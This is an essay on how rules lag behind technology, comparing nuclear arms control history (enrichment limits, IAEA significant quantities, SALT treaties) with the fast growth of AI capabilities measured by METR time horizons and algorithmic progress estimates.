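# Governing AI capabilities that change faster than rules can be revised

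## What happens to a rule when the technology it covers changes?

Governments have used law to limit the harms of railways, aircraft and radio. In the 2020s, the European Union and some American states began doing the same for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, large programs that learn from data to write text, produce computer code and carry out tasks. Regulators write a rule for a technology as it exists at one moment, then enforce it for years. If the technology changes in the meantime, the rule may cover the wrong things or require the wrong actions, even though its wording is the same.

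AI seems to present this difficulty in an extreme form, and people often compare it with nuclear weapons to show why. They argue that arms control negotiators had decades to learn about a weapon whose basic physics did not change, whereas AI capabilities and costs shift within months and laws take years to write and often years more to amend. Aza Raskin and Tristan Harris, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, say that "nukes don't make stronger nukes, but AI makes stronger AI", a line that Tekla Emborg quotes in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023). Either half of the comparison may be factually wrong.

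### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Lawyers call this general difficulty the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, set it out in 2011, and in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) he described it as a condition "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". A government can in principle respond by speeding up governance or slowing the technology. Emborg notes that speeding up oversight is less controversial, because slowing development or deployment meets opposition from politicians and industry.

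The Collingridge dilemma, an older idea, concerns the order of events more than their speed. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while people can still control a technology, they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. He added that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

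*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why the process that reveals a technology's effects also makes the technology harder to control. A young technology is still changing, and its effects show only once people build it into products, use it at scale and change their habits around it. Those changes also create businesses and customers with an interest in keeping things as they are. This can happen even when a technology develops slowly, as with cars, since millions of polluting ones were on the road before governments began to clean them up.

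The dilemma is less disabling in practice than its starkest wording suggests, according to the same article. Industrial democracies have done well against pollution from new processes when the harm spread in familiar ways, because a novel factory still emits known chemicals. They have also done well in civil aviation, where competent organisations run fairly standard equipment with several layers of backup. The record is worse for what the article calls "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", which is a fair description of a general-purpose AI model. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge himself recommended making choices that people can later correct, and wanted societies to keep several technical options open so as not to depend on one.

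### Trigger, duty and enforcement

A rule can go out of date in any of three parts. The trigger determines whom or what the rule covers. The duty is what those people must do. Enforcement is how officials find out who has not done it, and what they can do about it. Small drones caused problems for all three in American aviation law.

US federal law defines any device "designed to navigate or fly in the air" as an aircraft, including a drone weighing a few pounds. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, proposed rules for small drones, it explained that nobody could therefore legally fly one without registration, an airworthiness certificate and a certified operator, just as with a light aeroplane of 1,300 to 6,000 pounds (FAA, 2015). The standard certification process took about three to five years, and the agency acknowledged that a small drone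 would be technologically outdated by the end of it.

The duty to watch for other aircraft failed for another reason: drone operators had no way to perform it. A 1968 regulation requires every pilot to keep watch "so as to see and avoid other aircraft". Its drafters had in mind someone looking out of a cockpit, and one of the older provisions behind it mentioned pilots' preoccupation with cockpit duties. A person standing in a field with a controller does not have that view, so the FAA concluded that small drones could not comply at all. The danger of collision remained, and the agency proposed that the operator instead keep the drone close enough to see with the naked eye. In a milder case, recorded in the Federal Register (2006), the US government's official journal, the FAA excused Bell Helicopter from carrying and displaying the usual documents in aircraft with nobody on board.

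Enforcement failed even where the rule's trigger and duty made sense. It is reasonable to make owners register a drone and mark it with a number, but the marks identified an owner "normally only upon physical examination", according to the FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019). They were little help to a police officer watching a drone in flight. The remedy was a signal that the drone sends out as it flies, which the FAA's *Executive Summary Final Rule on Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft (Part 89)* (2020) likens to a "digital license plate".

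A trigger can also cover too little. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, illustrates both errors with the old classroom rule "no vehicles in the park". If the rule is meant to keep out noise and fumes, it would needlessly ban a silent, clean future car that bounces harmlessly off people, but it would not cover a noisy hovering car that flies above the park. Her real example of a rule that covers too little is the American Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress wanted copyright owners to be compensated for digital copying and wrote the Act for digital tape, the way such copying was done at the time. Most copying then moved to the internet, outside the Act's scope.

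Changing what triggers a rule can fix one that covers too much or too little, but it can't fix a duty that no longer makes sense. Sometimes every part of a rule still works as written, but its effect has reversed. To keep the range open for herds, some American states once let farmers recover for damage by roaming cattle only if they had put up a proper fence. Bennett Moses recounts that when barbed wire made fencing cheap, farmers fenced their land and the laws no longer kept the range open.

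She adds that nearly every rule covers slightly too much or too little from its first day, because drafters choose to give up some precision to make the rule easy to follow. A later invention upsets that balance through no fault of the drafters, and even a careful drafter cannot fully guard against it.

### Revision lag

Revision lag is the time between a technical change that makes a rule fit badly and the correction of the rule. It has five stages:

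- noticing that the rule no longer fits;
- agreeing that it needs fixing, and roughly how;
- drafting the new text;
- adopting it;
- complying, as the people covered change what they do.

The drone "license plate" rule shows how long the later stages can take. In 2016, Congress directed the FAA to develop identification standards. The agency published a proposal on the last day of 2019 and had a final rule a year later. The proposal gave operators three years to comply, and Flying's *FAA Remote ID Rule for Drones Takes Full Effect* reports that the agency began with a period of discretionary enforcement before the rule applied in full. Drafting and adopting the rule alone took more than four years, even though Congress had already decided that something should be done.

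In other cases the delay comes nearer the start. An 1872 California statute presumed that a husband living with his wife was the father of her child, unless he was impotent. Courts were hearing blood-test evidence in paternity suits from the 1930s, according to Bennett Moses, but the state did not let such tests rebut the presumption until 1980. It is hard to believe that nobody had noticed the problem. The old rule also protected marriages and children from dispute, and some legislators may have preferred it for that reason. Part of what looks like lag can therefore be disagreement about whether the rule is wrong.

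How much a lag matters depends on how often the technology changes. Suppose a change makes a rule outdated every *T* years, and each correction takes *L* years. As long as *L* is shorter than *T*, the rule fits badly for a fraction *L*/*T* of the time. With a five-year lag and a change every twenty years, that is a quarter of the time, which would probably be tolerable in most legal systems. If changes come every two years, each correction addresses a problem that a newer one has already replaced, so the rule never fits. The FAA described this problem for one product in its remark about certifying drones.

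How easily a rule can be revised also depends on the kind of law it is. To amend a statute, a legislature must pass another. A minister, agency or commission makes secondary legislation under powers granted by a statute. Examples are the FAA's regulations and the EU's delegated acts, which let the European Commission supplement or amend what the EU treaty calls "certain non-essential elements" of a law without repeating the full legislative procedure. Emborg favours wide use of delegated acts for AI, and responds to concerns about democratic control by noting that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, can object to a delegated act or revoke the Commission's power to make them.

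Secondary legislation saves time mainly at the adoption stage. It does not make anyone notice a problem sooner, and the drone identification rule took as long as it did even though an agency, rather than Congress, wrote it.

### What AI rules measure

Many government rules for advanced AI apply to a model or its developer once the model's training compute passes a set amount, called a compute threshold. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. During training, developers run data through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters or "weights", until its output improves. Compute is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. The EU's threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models, for instance, is 10^25 FLOP, a 1 followed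 by 25 zeros. A machine performing a million billion operations a second would take about 317 years to do that many, though ten thousand such machines working together would take less than two weeks.

Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses each time it answers or acts, and a threshold on training compute does not count it. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach a given capability with less training compute. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, so the models that qualify change from year to year, although laws usually try to define the term with a compute figure.

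An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Open weights mostly affect enforcement, because a regulator can order a company to withdraw a service, but the company cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

Leicht's mid-2025 essay *A Moving Target* offers the EU's AI Act as an example of what can go wrong with such triggers. The Act's drafters first targeted finished applications, then added a compute threshold when general-purpose models took over. Developers then turned to inference compute for further gains. Leicht concludes that nobody yet knows enough about advanced AI to regulate it comprehensively, though he supports more modest steps such as transparency requirements.

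### How much does general law already cover?

Some legal scholars think the claim that law lags behind technology is exaggerated. Bennett Moses (2003) wrote in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, "All conduct, including conduct aided by technology, is subject to law." Killing someone with a newly invented device is murder, and a new model of car has to obey the existing rules of the road. On her account, most inventions require very little change to the law.

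Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, takes the argument much further and applies it to AI. "Fraud is still fraud," he writes, and he thinks the long-standing law of negligence, contract, defamation and defective products is ready for most of what AI will bring. His best example is defamation. ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Defamation requires publication and fault but has never required a human author, so the law can apply even though no human composed the sentence. A Georgia court once allowed liability against a telephone company whose directory misprinted a garage's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". On Dickinson's reading, an AI company is liable if a defective design produced the falsehood, or if the company learns of it and keeps publishing it when it could have corrected it.

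He also argues against specific rules, which he says entrench established firms and become outdated quickly. He gives the example of early American elevator laws, which in many states made it illegal for anyone under eighteen to operate an elevator faster than 200 feet per minute, a little over two miles an hour.

This seems right about much ordinary harm, but it is weaker where nobody can say who was at fault, as Dickinson partly concedes. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, the cause may be a coding choice, the training data or an interaction between subsystems that no engineer foresaw. Dickinson expects courts to settle such cases using existing principles. Leicht is more doubtful, and thinks liability works much better for ordinary products than for AI systems that act on their own. Even Bennett Moses, who often prefers judges to legislators here, calls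 the common law (law that judges make case by case) slow and piecemeal. Judges can't refuse to decide a dispute because the law is unclear, but they can rule only after someone brings it to court.

General wording also has a drawback. Bennett Moses imagines a law requiring a particular type of brake, which would become outdated as soon as a better type appeared. A law requiring a certain stopping distance would last longer. A law that everyone must "act so as to preserve human life" might never become outdated, but it would be unlikely to make carmakers design safer cars.

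General law already applies to new technology, so the technology does not operate in a legal vacuum. The difficulty remains for rules that tell particular people what to do before anything has gone wrong, because those rules have to describe the technology. Governments could do without them if lawsuits after the fact could deal with every harm. The UCLA article makes a related reservation about its own success stories, counting controls that lag and then catch up as a success only where the damage is not sudden or irreversible.

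## Did nuclear weapons technology stay fixed while arms control was built?

Governments built nuclear arms control over roughly fifty years. Some of its rules control the materials that every nuclear bomb needs, and others limit the missiles, submarines and aircraft that carry the bombs. Arms control had a largely stationary target in the materials, but not in the weapons. Even for materials, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 1983) told lay readers that "neither nuclear technology nor its accompanying safeguards are static". Safeguards are the agency's inspections of civil nuclear sites and its checks on countries' records of nuclear material.

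### A timeline from 1945 to 1997

Some scientists wanted international control before anyone had tested a bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged the United States and the Soviet Union to negotiate in the last two years of World War II, according to SIPRI's *A history of non-proliferation efforts*. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, which would have put the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and more than a decade passed before any international inspectorate existed.

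| Year | Weapons and nuclear technology | Rules and institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | The United States tests and uses the first fission bombs | |
| 1946 | | The Baruch Plan goes to the UN and fails |
| 1952 | The United States tests a hydrogen bomb | |
| 1953–54 | | President Eisenhower proposes "Atoms for Peace"; an American official suggests a 20% limit on exported uranium |
| 1957 | | The IAEA begins work |
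| 1959–60 | Intercontinental missiles enter service | |
| 1960s–70s | Centrifuges begin to replace gaseous diffusion | |
| 1963 | | Washington and Moscow reach agreements in the wake of the Cuban missile crisis |
| 1968 | | The Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature (in force 1970) |
| 1970 | The first missiles with several independently aimed warheads go on alert | |
| 1972 | | SALT I limits missile launchers |
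| 1979 | | SALT II limits missiles with several warheads |
| 1991 | Inspectors uncover Iraq's hidden weapons programme | START sets numerical limits on warheads |
| 1992 | | Supplier countries lengthen their export-control lists |
| 1997 | | The IAEA adopts the Model Additional Protocol |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, twenty-three years after the first bomb. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. The first limits on offensive missiles followed in 1972. Negotiators had decades, but the weapons changed during that time, and those of 1972 had little in common with those of 1945 except a fissile core.

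### What every bomb needs

A nuclear explosion needs fissile material, whose atoms split in a chain reaction. The most important fissile materials are uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and neither occurs naturally in usable form. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235 (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium*, 2021). A bomb-maker has to enrich it, which means raising that share, typically to more than 90%. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a bomb-maker has to separate it chemically from the rest of the irradiated fuel, a process called reprocessing.

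The hydrogen bomb made nuclear weapons far more powerful but did not remove the need for plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The first nuclear bombs exploded with the force of 15 to 20 kilotons (thousand tons) of TNT. By 1952 ordinary fission bombs had reached 500 kilotons, and hydrogen bombs, which get much of their energy from fusing light atoms, raised yields to millions of tons, according to *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (Brown and Glaser, 2016). But a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off. Modern American hydrogen bombs use less than 4 kg of plutonium for this, according to *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995), a report for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. Inspectors who track plutonium therefore guard against both types of bomb, and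 the IAEA never needed a separate rule for hydrogen bombs.

### The 20% line

International practice calls uranium "highly enriched" once uranium-235 makes up 20% of it, and "low-enriched" below that. Brown and Glaser trace the figure to a memorandum of 1954 by Lawrence Hafstad, an official at the US Atomic Energy Commission. The United States wanted to export small research reactors and needed to decide what fuel could safely go with them. Hafstad took as his test a bomb of one kiloton and estimated how much uranium it would take:

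*M* = 2 / *ε*^1.7

Here *M* is the mass of uranium in kilograms and *ε* is the fraction of it that is uranium-235. The formula gives about 2.3 kg for weapon-grade uranium at 93% enrichment and 31 kg at 20%. Hafstad trusted the formula less at low enrichments. On advice from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, he treated uranium enriched up to 10% as safe in any amount.

Hafstad thought a bomb made from uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% would require "the utmost ingenuity", though he did not rule one out. He accepted 20% because reactors would run nearly as well on it as on weapon-grade fuel, and he covered the remaining risk by requiring that no country hold more uranium than his formula allowed. This second condition did not last. American firms sold bigger reactors than Hafstad had expected, with 20 to 30 kg of uranium in the core, so a single refuelling could take a customer past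 the 31 kg limit. In 1958 the United States gave up the 20% limit as well and began exporting weapon-grade fuel, almost 18 tons of it by 1978. It later began converting reactors back to fuel below 20% because of worries about proliferation. Nobody revived the limit on mass, which Brown and Glaser say was forgotten.

*About the Enrichment Limit for Research Reactor Conversion* (Glaser, 2005) reviews a better argument for the line than the one Hafstad had, which is that fuel enriched to just under 20% gives research reactors the lowest overall proliferation risk. Lower enrichment makes the uranium itself less useful for a bomb, but it also adds uranium-238, some of which the reactor turns into plutonium.

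Changes in civil reactors are now straining the line. Today's power reactors burn fuel enriched to less than 5%, but many proposed small reactors would use fuel enriched to 10–20%, the kind Hafstad wanted to ration. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024) reports that an article in *Science* found such fuel can be used directly in weapons, contrary to a common assumption. Seven months later, the head of the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons said it was "finalizing plans" for a National Academies study of the risk, according to IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025). The memorandum had correctly warned of this risk seventy years earlier.

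### Are the IAEA's "significant quantities" too high?

Inspectors also need to know how much missing material should alarm them. The IAEA uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, it rises to 75 kg of uranium-235, because that uranium would normally need further enrichment before use in a bomb. At just under 20%, that is about 375 kg of uranium, about twelve times the amount Hafstad's formula gives for a one-kiloton bomb.

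The IAEA took its "significant quantity" figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium from a 1967 UN document, and they allow for material that a bomb-maker would lose in manufacturing. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) shows that the figures were in the agency's first safeguards glossary in 1980 and are still in the 2022 edition. They determine how often inspectors visit, because the aim is to prevent anyone from removing a significant quantity between visits.

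Cochran and Paine call these values "technically indefensible" and want them cut about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. The Nagasaki bomb used 6.1 kg of plutonium and yielded 20 kilotons. They calculate that the same design with a 3 kg core would still have yielded one kiloton, enough to devastate about forty city blocks. More skilful designs compress the core more and need less plutonium. In 1951 the United States tested a device that used only 1 to 2 kg and also yielded about a kiloton.

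Cochran and Paine illustrate the consequences with a plant that makes plutonium fuel. Each year about 15 kg of plutonium sticks in the pipes and machinery, and operators can measure this residue to within about 10%, so the uncertainty grows by 1.5 kg a year. It takes about five years to approach 8 kg, the point at which the IAEA would become seriously concerned. With a threshold of 1 kg, the agency would have to ask for a shutdown and clean-out within the first year. During the four-year difference, they argue, someone could remove enough plutonium for six more bombs and hide the loss within the measurement error.

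The agency hardly disputed the physics. Its spokesman, David Kyd, told the Wall Street Journal in 1994 that it had known for some time that the figures were too high, and added, "We are in the hands of our member states." He thought lower thresholds could easily double the $68 million inspection budget. In a more guarded formal reply, the head of the safeguards department said that repeated reviews had considered the mass of material, its isotopic make-up, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of inspection, and had not found enough reason to change the figures. The reply also pointed out that inspectors have some chance of detecting a theft of any size, including one of 7.9 kg.

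This last point has some merit. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, a 1995 report for the US Congress, explains why a thief cannot rely on measurement error. Suppose a large plant's annual figure is uncertain by 80 kg either way. If a thief takes 80 kg, the plant might have over-measured by the same amount, which would hide the theft. But the error could just as easily run the other way, leaving the books 160 kg short. However, the report also acknowledges the critics' main point, that less than one significant quantity can be enough for a bomb.

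Carson Mark, who had run weapon design at Los Alamos, made a different objection. He agreed that experts could build a weapon with less material but doubted that terrorists could, and he thought announcing a lower standard would be a mistake. Cochran and Paine reply that safeguards also apply to countries such as Japan and Germany, which have plenty of experts, and that the key facts about compressing a core had already been published.

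The US government uses stricter thresholds at home. Its nuclear regulator requires the tightest security for 2 kg of plutonium or more. Moore notes that the Department of Energy's equivalent of the significant quantity is 4 kg. He adds that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it adopted the same figure. He considers the IAEA chronically underfunded and calls any change politically charged.

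On this evidence, the 8 kg figure appears to have been wrong when the UN published it, rather than made wrong by later weapons. American designers already knew how to build a weapon with less sixteen years earlier, and that knowledge has since spread to more people. The figure has lasted because member states would have to pay for a better one, so its survival is not evidence that it is accurate.

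### SALT I and the multiplication of warheads

The rules on weapons were much less successful. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* reports that the United States and the Soviet Union reached an agreement in May 1972, after two and a half years of talks. The agreement froze land-based missile silos at 1,054 for the Americans and 1,618 for the Soviets, and capped submarine launch tubes at 710 and 950 respectively. It left out bombers and set no limit on warheads.

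Launchers were a sensible thing to count. A satellite can photograph a silo, but it cannot see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. In 1969 the distinction made no difference, because the United States had 1,710 missile launchers and 1,700 missile warheads. (Ten of the missiles carried radio transmitters for sending launch orders.)

Then engineers worked out how to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a separate target. The American Minuteman III, which carried up to three warheads, went on alert in August 1970. The Poseidon submarine missile, which carried up to ten, followed in March 1971. SALT I allowed this. NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) (SALT II)* records that the two sides kept the right to modernise and replace their missiles as long as they did not significantly enlarge the silos. An air force could therefore replace a one-warhead missile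 with a three-warhead missile in the same silo and report the same number of launchers.

The table adds up the land-based and submarine-launched missiles in Norris, Arkin and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987* and leaves out bombers.

| End of year | US launchers | US warheads | US warheads per launcher | Soviet launchers | Soviet warheads | Soviet warheads per launcher |
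|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 1,710 | 1,700 | 1.0 | 1,274 | 1,247 | 1.0 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2.4 | 2,050 | 2,005 | 1.0 |
| 1979 | 1,710 | 7,232 | 4.2 | 2,391 | 6,003 | 2.5 |
| 1986 | 1,645 | 7,797 | 4.7 | 2,346 | 9,308 | 4.0 |

The number of American launchers did not increase between 1972 and 1979, as the limit required, but American missile warheads still rose by about 80% and Soviet ones tripled.

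With bombers included, the American total rose from 7,601 to 10,800 over those seven years and the Soviet total from 2,573 to 6,571. These are estimates. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1945-1996*, later revised the Soviet totals slightly, to 2,550 and 6,700. The Pentagon's published figures were lower, at 5,700 American and 2,500 Soviet in mid-1972 and 9,200 and 5,000 at the start of 1979, partly because they left out some of the weapons available to bombers. In December 1980 Britain's defence secretary gave Parliament figures of about 9,000 and 8,500 (Hansard, 1980). All the series show steep growth under a treaty meant to limit the arms race.

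This was hardly a surprise, since the new missiles had been on alert for twenty-one months when the leaders signed. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* partly blames a one-year delay in opening the talks, which were due to begin in autumn 1968. During that year the United States successfully tested its multiple warheads, five years ahead of the Soviet Union. It presumably then had less reason to negotiate away its lead.

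The US lead did not last. Podvig, in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), points out that Soviet land-based missiles were relatively large, which helped the Soviet Union once it had multiple warheads too. According to figures from Norris and colleagues, it had more warheads on land-based missiles than the United States by the end of 1977, and about three times as many by 1986.

SALT II, which the two countries signed in June 1979, addressed this problem by limiting the number of missiles with multiple warheads. Neither side could see how many warheads the other's missiles carried, so the treaty credited each type of missile with the largest number it had released in a flight test, which the other side could observe. The American Trident I was designed to carry eight warheads, but the treaty's documents list it at seven because that was the most it had actually released by 1 May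 1979. Norris and Cochran note that it would have counted as eight if simulated releases had been included.

The US Senate never approved SALT II, but the United States followed it for several years anyway, and in 1985 took the submarine *Sam Rayburn* out of service to stay under the treaty's ceiling. Podvig judges that the treaty limited multiple warheads only moderately, and the table supports this. No treaty limited the number of warheads themselves until START in July 1991. SALT II's partial fix came almost nine years after the first Minuteman III, and START's fuller one came almost twenty-one years after it.

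### Centrifuges, export lists and Iraq

The technology for making bomb material also changed. The early American enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. These plants were enormous and used vast amounts of electricity. A gas centrifuge instead spins the gas so that the heavier uranium-238 moves outwards. Centrifuges need a small fraction of the power and have completely replaced diffusion. The two large plants that China began building in late 2024 both use centrifuges, according to *China to operate two more large enrichment plants* (Zhang, 2026), which followed the construction of one of them by satellite.

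A centrifuge plant is smaller than a diffusion plant and much easier to hide. The same machines can make either reactor fuel or weapons material, and NTI's *Nuclear 101* says that only legal prohibitions separate the two uses. Neither fact affects how much uranium a bomb needs, so the IAEA's quantities and the 20% line survived the switch to centrifuges. But the switch mattered a great deal for enforcement, because inspectors at the time visited only the sites that governments told them about.

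After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq found a weapons programme "far more advanced than almost anyone had suspected" (Hirsch 2004). Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had passed its inspections. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* recounts that some of the secret work had taken place in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting.

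The gap was there from the start and was not caused by technology outrunning the rules. The IAEA already had the power to ask for special inspections of undeclared sites, but it had never carried one out before 1991. The Office of Technology Assessment attributes this mainly to a lack of political support among member states. Roger Richter, a former inspector, had told a congressional hearing in 1981 that inspectors had to train themselves to ignore signs of secret activity nearby. Of the stages of revision lag, noticing the fault took no more than about ten years, but agreement to act on it came only after a scandal.

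Some fixes then came quickly. In February 1992 the IAEA's board reaffirmed the right to special inspections. It also asked governments for the design of a new plant at least 180 days before construction began. The previous deadline was 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In April the Nuclear Suppliers Group, then 27 exporting countries, agreed to control thousands of "dual-use" items, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The list had 65 categories, including certain lasers, carbon fibres and computer-controlled machine tools. Members also stopped selling specifically nuclear goods to any country that did not put all its nuclear sites under safeguards. This blocked a possible Russian reactor sale to India and a French one to Pakistan. China, a significant exporter, stayed outside the arrangement.

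All that took little more than a year after the war, and it needed no new treaty. But unlike the 8 kg figure, an export list names particular machines and materials, so suppliers have to revise it when manufacturing changes or it will miss things. They have also tightened the conditions of sale. By 2012 their guidelines ruled out transfers of enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty or in breach of it (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2012).

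Giving inspectors wider access took longer. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that amending the Non-Proliferation Treaty was probably unworkable, because of the amendment procedure and for political reasons. The IAEA and its members instead wrote a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, for each country to sign separately. Countries that adopt it have to supply more information about their nuclear activities and open more places to inspectors. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* describes a five-year effort that ended in agreement in 1997, about six years after the discoveries in Iraq.

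Six years produced only the text of the protocol, which each country could choose whether to adopt. By December 2021, 138 countries had put it into effect, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. That is about fifty fewer than the 190 where the IAEA applied some type of safeguards in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

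### Why controls on materials aged more slowly

Controls on plutonium and enriched uranium lasted because no one has designed a bomb that needs neither. Between 1945 and the 1960s, engineers made bombs hundreds of times more powerful and put them on rockets that could cross an ocean in half an hour, but each bomb still needed a few kilograms of one of these materials. No comparable physical constraint tied each launcher to one warhead, and the match lasted only while designers put a single warhead on each missile. In the 1970s, the American ratio of warheads to launchers doubled about every five years, faster than the treaties were revised to account for it, since SALT II came seven years after SALT I.

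The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the other half of the 1972 agreements, held up better. It limited each side to 200 and later 100 interceptors for shooting down missiles, and it stayed in force until the United States withdrew in 2002. So a rule that counts weapons need not become outdated quickly. SALT I did because, through bad luck or bad judgment, it counted missile launchers just before they stopped being the most important part of a missile force.

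The popular contrast between fixed nuclear technology and fast-changing AI therefore holds for fissile material, although some of the numbers were doubtful from the beginning and governments have left them alone largely because of the cost. It doesn't hold for the weapons, because when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit launchers in 1972, both with excellent technical advice, the multiple-warhead missiles that would undermine the limit were already on alert in American silos.

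## How fast do AI capabilities and costs change?

On the best-known measure, AI ability has doubled about every four months in recent years. By comparison, the number of warheads on each American missile launcher doubled about every five years in the 1970s, and arms treaties could not keep up. The AI measure covers only the best models' performance on certain kinds of test. The compute needed to match those models, the price of using them and the time before anyone can download an equivalent all change at different rates, and most rules depend on only one or two of these.

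### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses a model's ability as a length of time. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, judged by how long a human expert needs, at which it should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. Skilled professionals first attempt the tasks, most of which are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools for acting on a computer, then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

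*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* hours, *H* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how sharply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so an experienced employee would often need less time.

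According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), the longest AI time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that it has more recently doubled every four months.

Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, had trouble predicting even one year of this growth. In mid-January 2026, the best model METR had measured, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours, and Cotra guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR put the next version, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra thought the forecast was much too low. But the new measurement was very imprecise, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the horizon of Opus 4.6 might have been barely longer than its predecessor's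 or more than ten times as long.

The interval was so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. In May 2026 it began warning readers that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It added much longer tasks in November. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

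Scores also rose quickly on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert reasoning across many disciplines. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, in a paper of the same name, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% in its announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, though the model used tools, which may account for some of the gain. Officials who relied on this test to tell when a rule was out of date would have needed a new test within two years.

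*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with an allowance for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found a different problem, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

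The trend is more reliable than any single point on it, but some doublings represent more progress than others. The latest doublings are harder to dismiss because they are well beyond the range where doubling was easy.

### Why do estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much?

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, because new models usually combine better methods with more compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6.

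The calculation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows where much of the spread comes from. It places models on a single scale of capability and splits each model's position into a part due to training compute and a part due to better methods. Better methods added 0.297 units a year. Multiplying the compute by *e*, about 2.7, added 0.168 units. The yearly saving in compute is therefore:

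exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The ratio is in an exponent, so a modest error in it produces a large error in the result. If extra compute had added 0.1 units instead of 0.168, the same yearly gain would imply a saving of about 19 times. The paper's alternative estimates range from 1 to 50 times. The result also depends on which models are compared. The sixfold figure comes from following the most capable models of each period, while following those with the best methods gives about ninefold.

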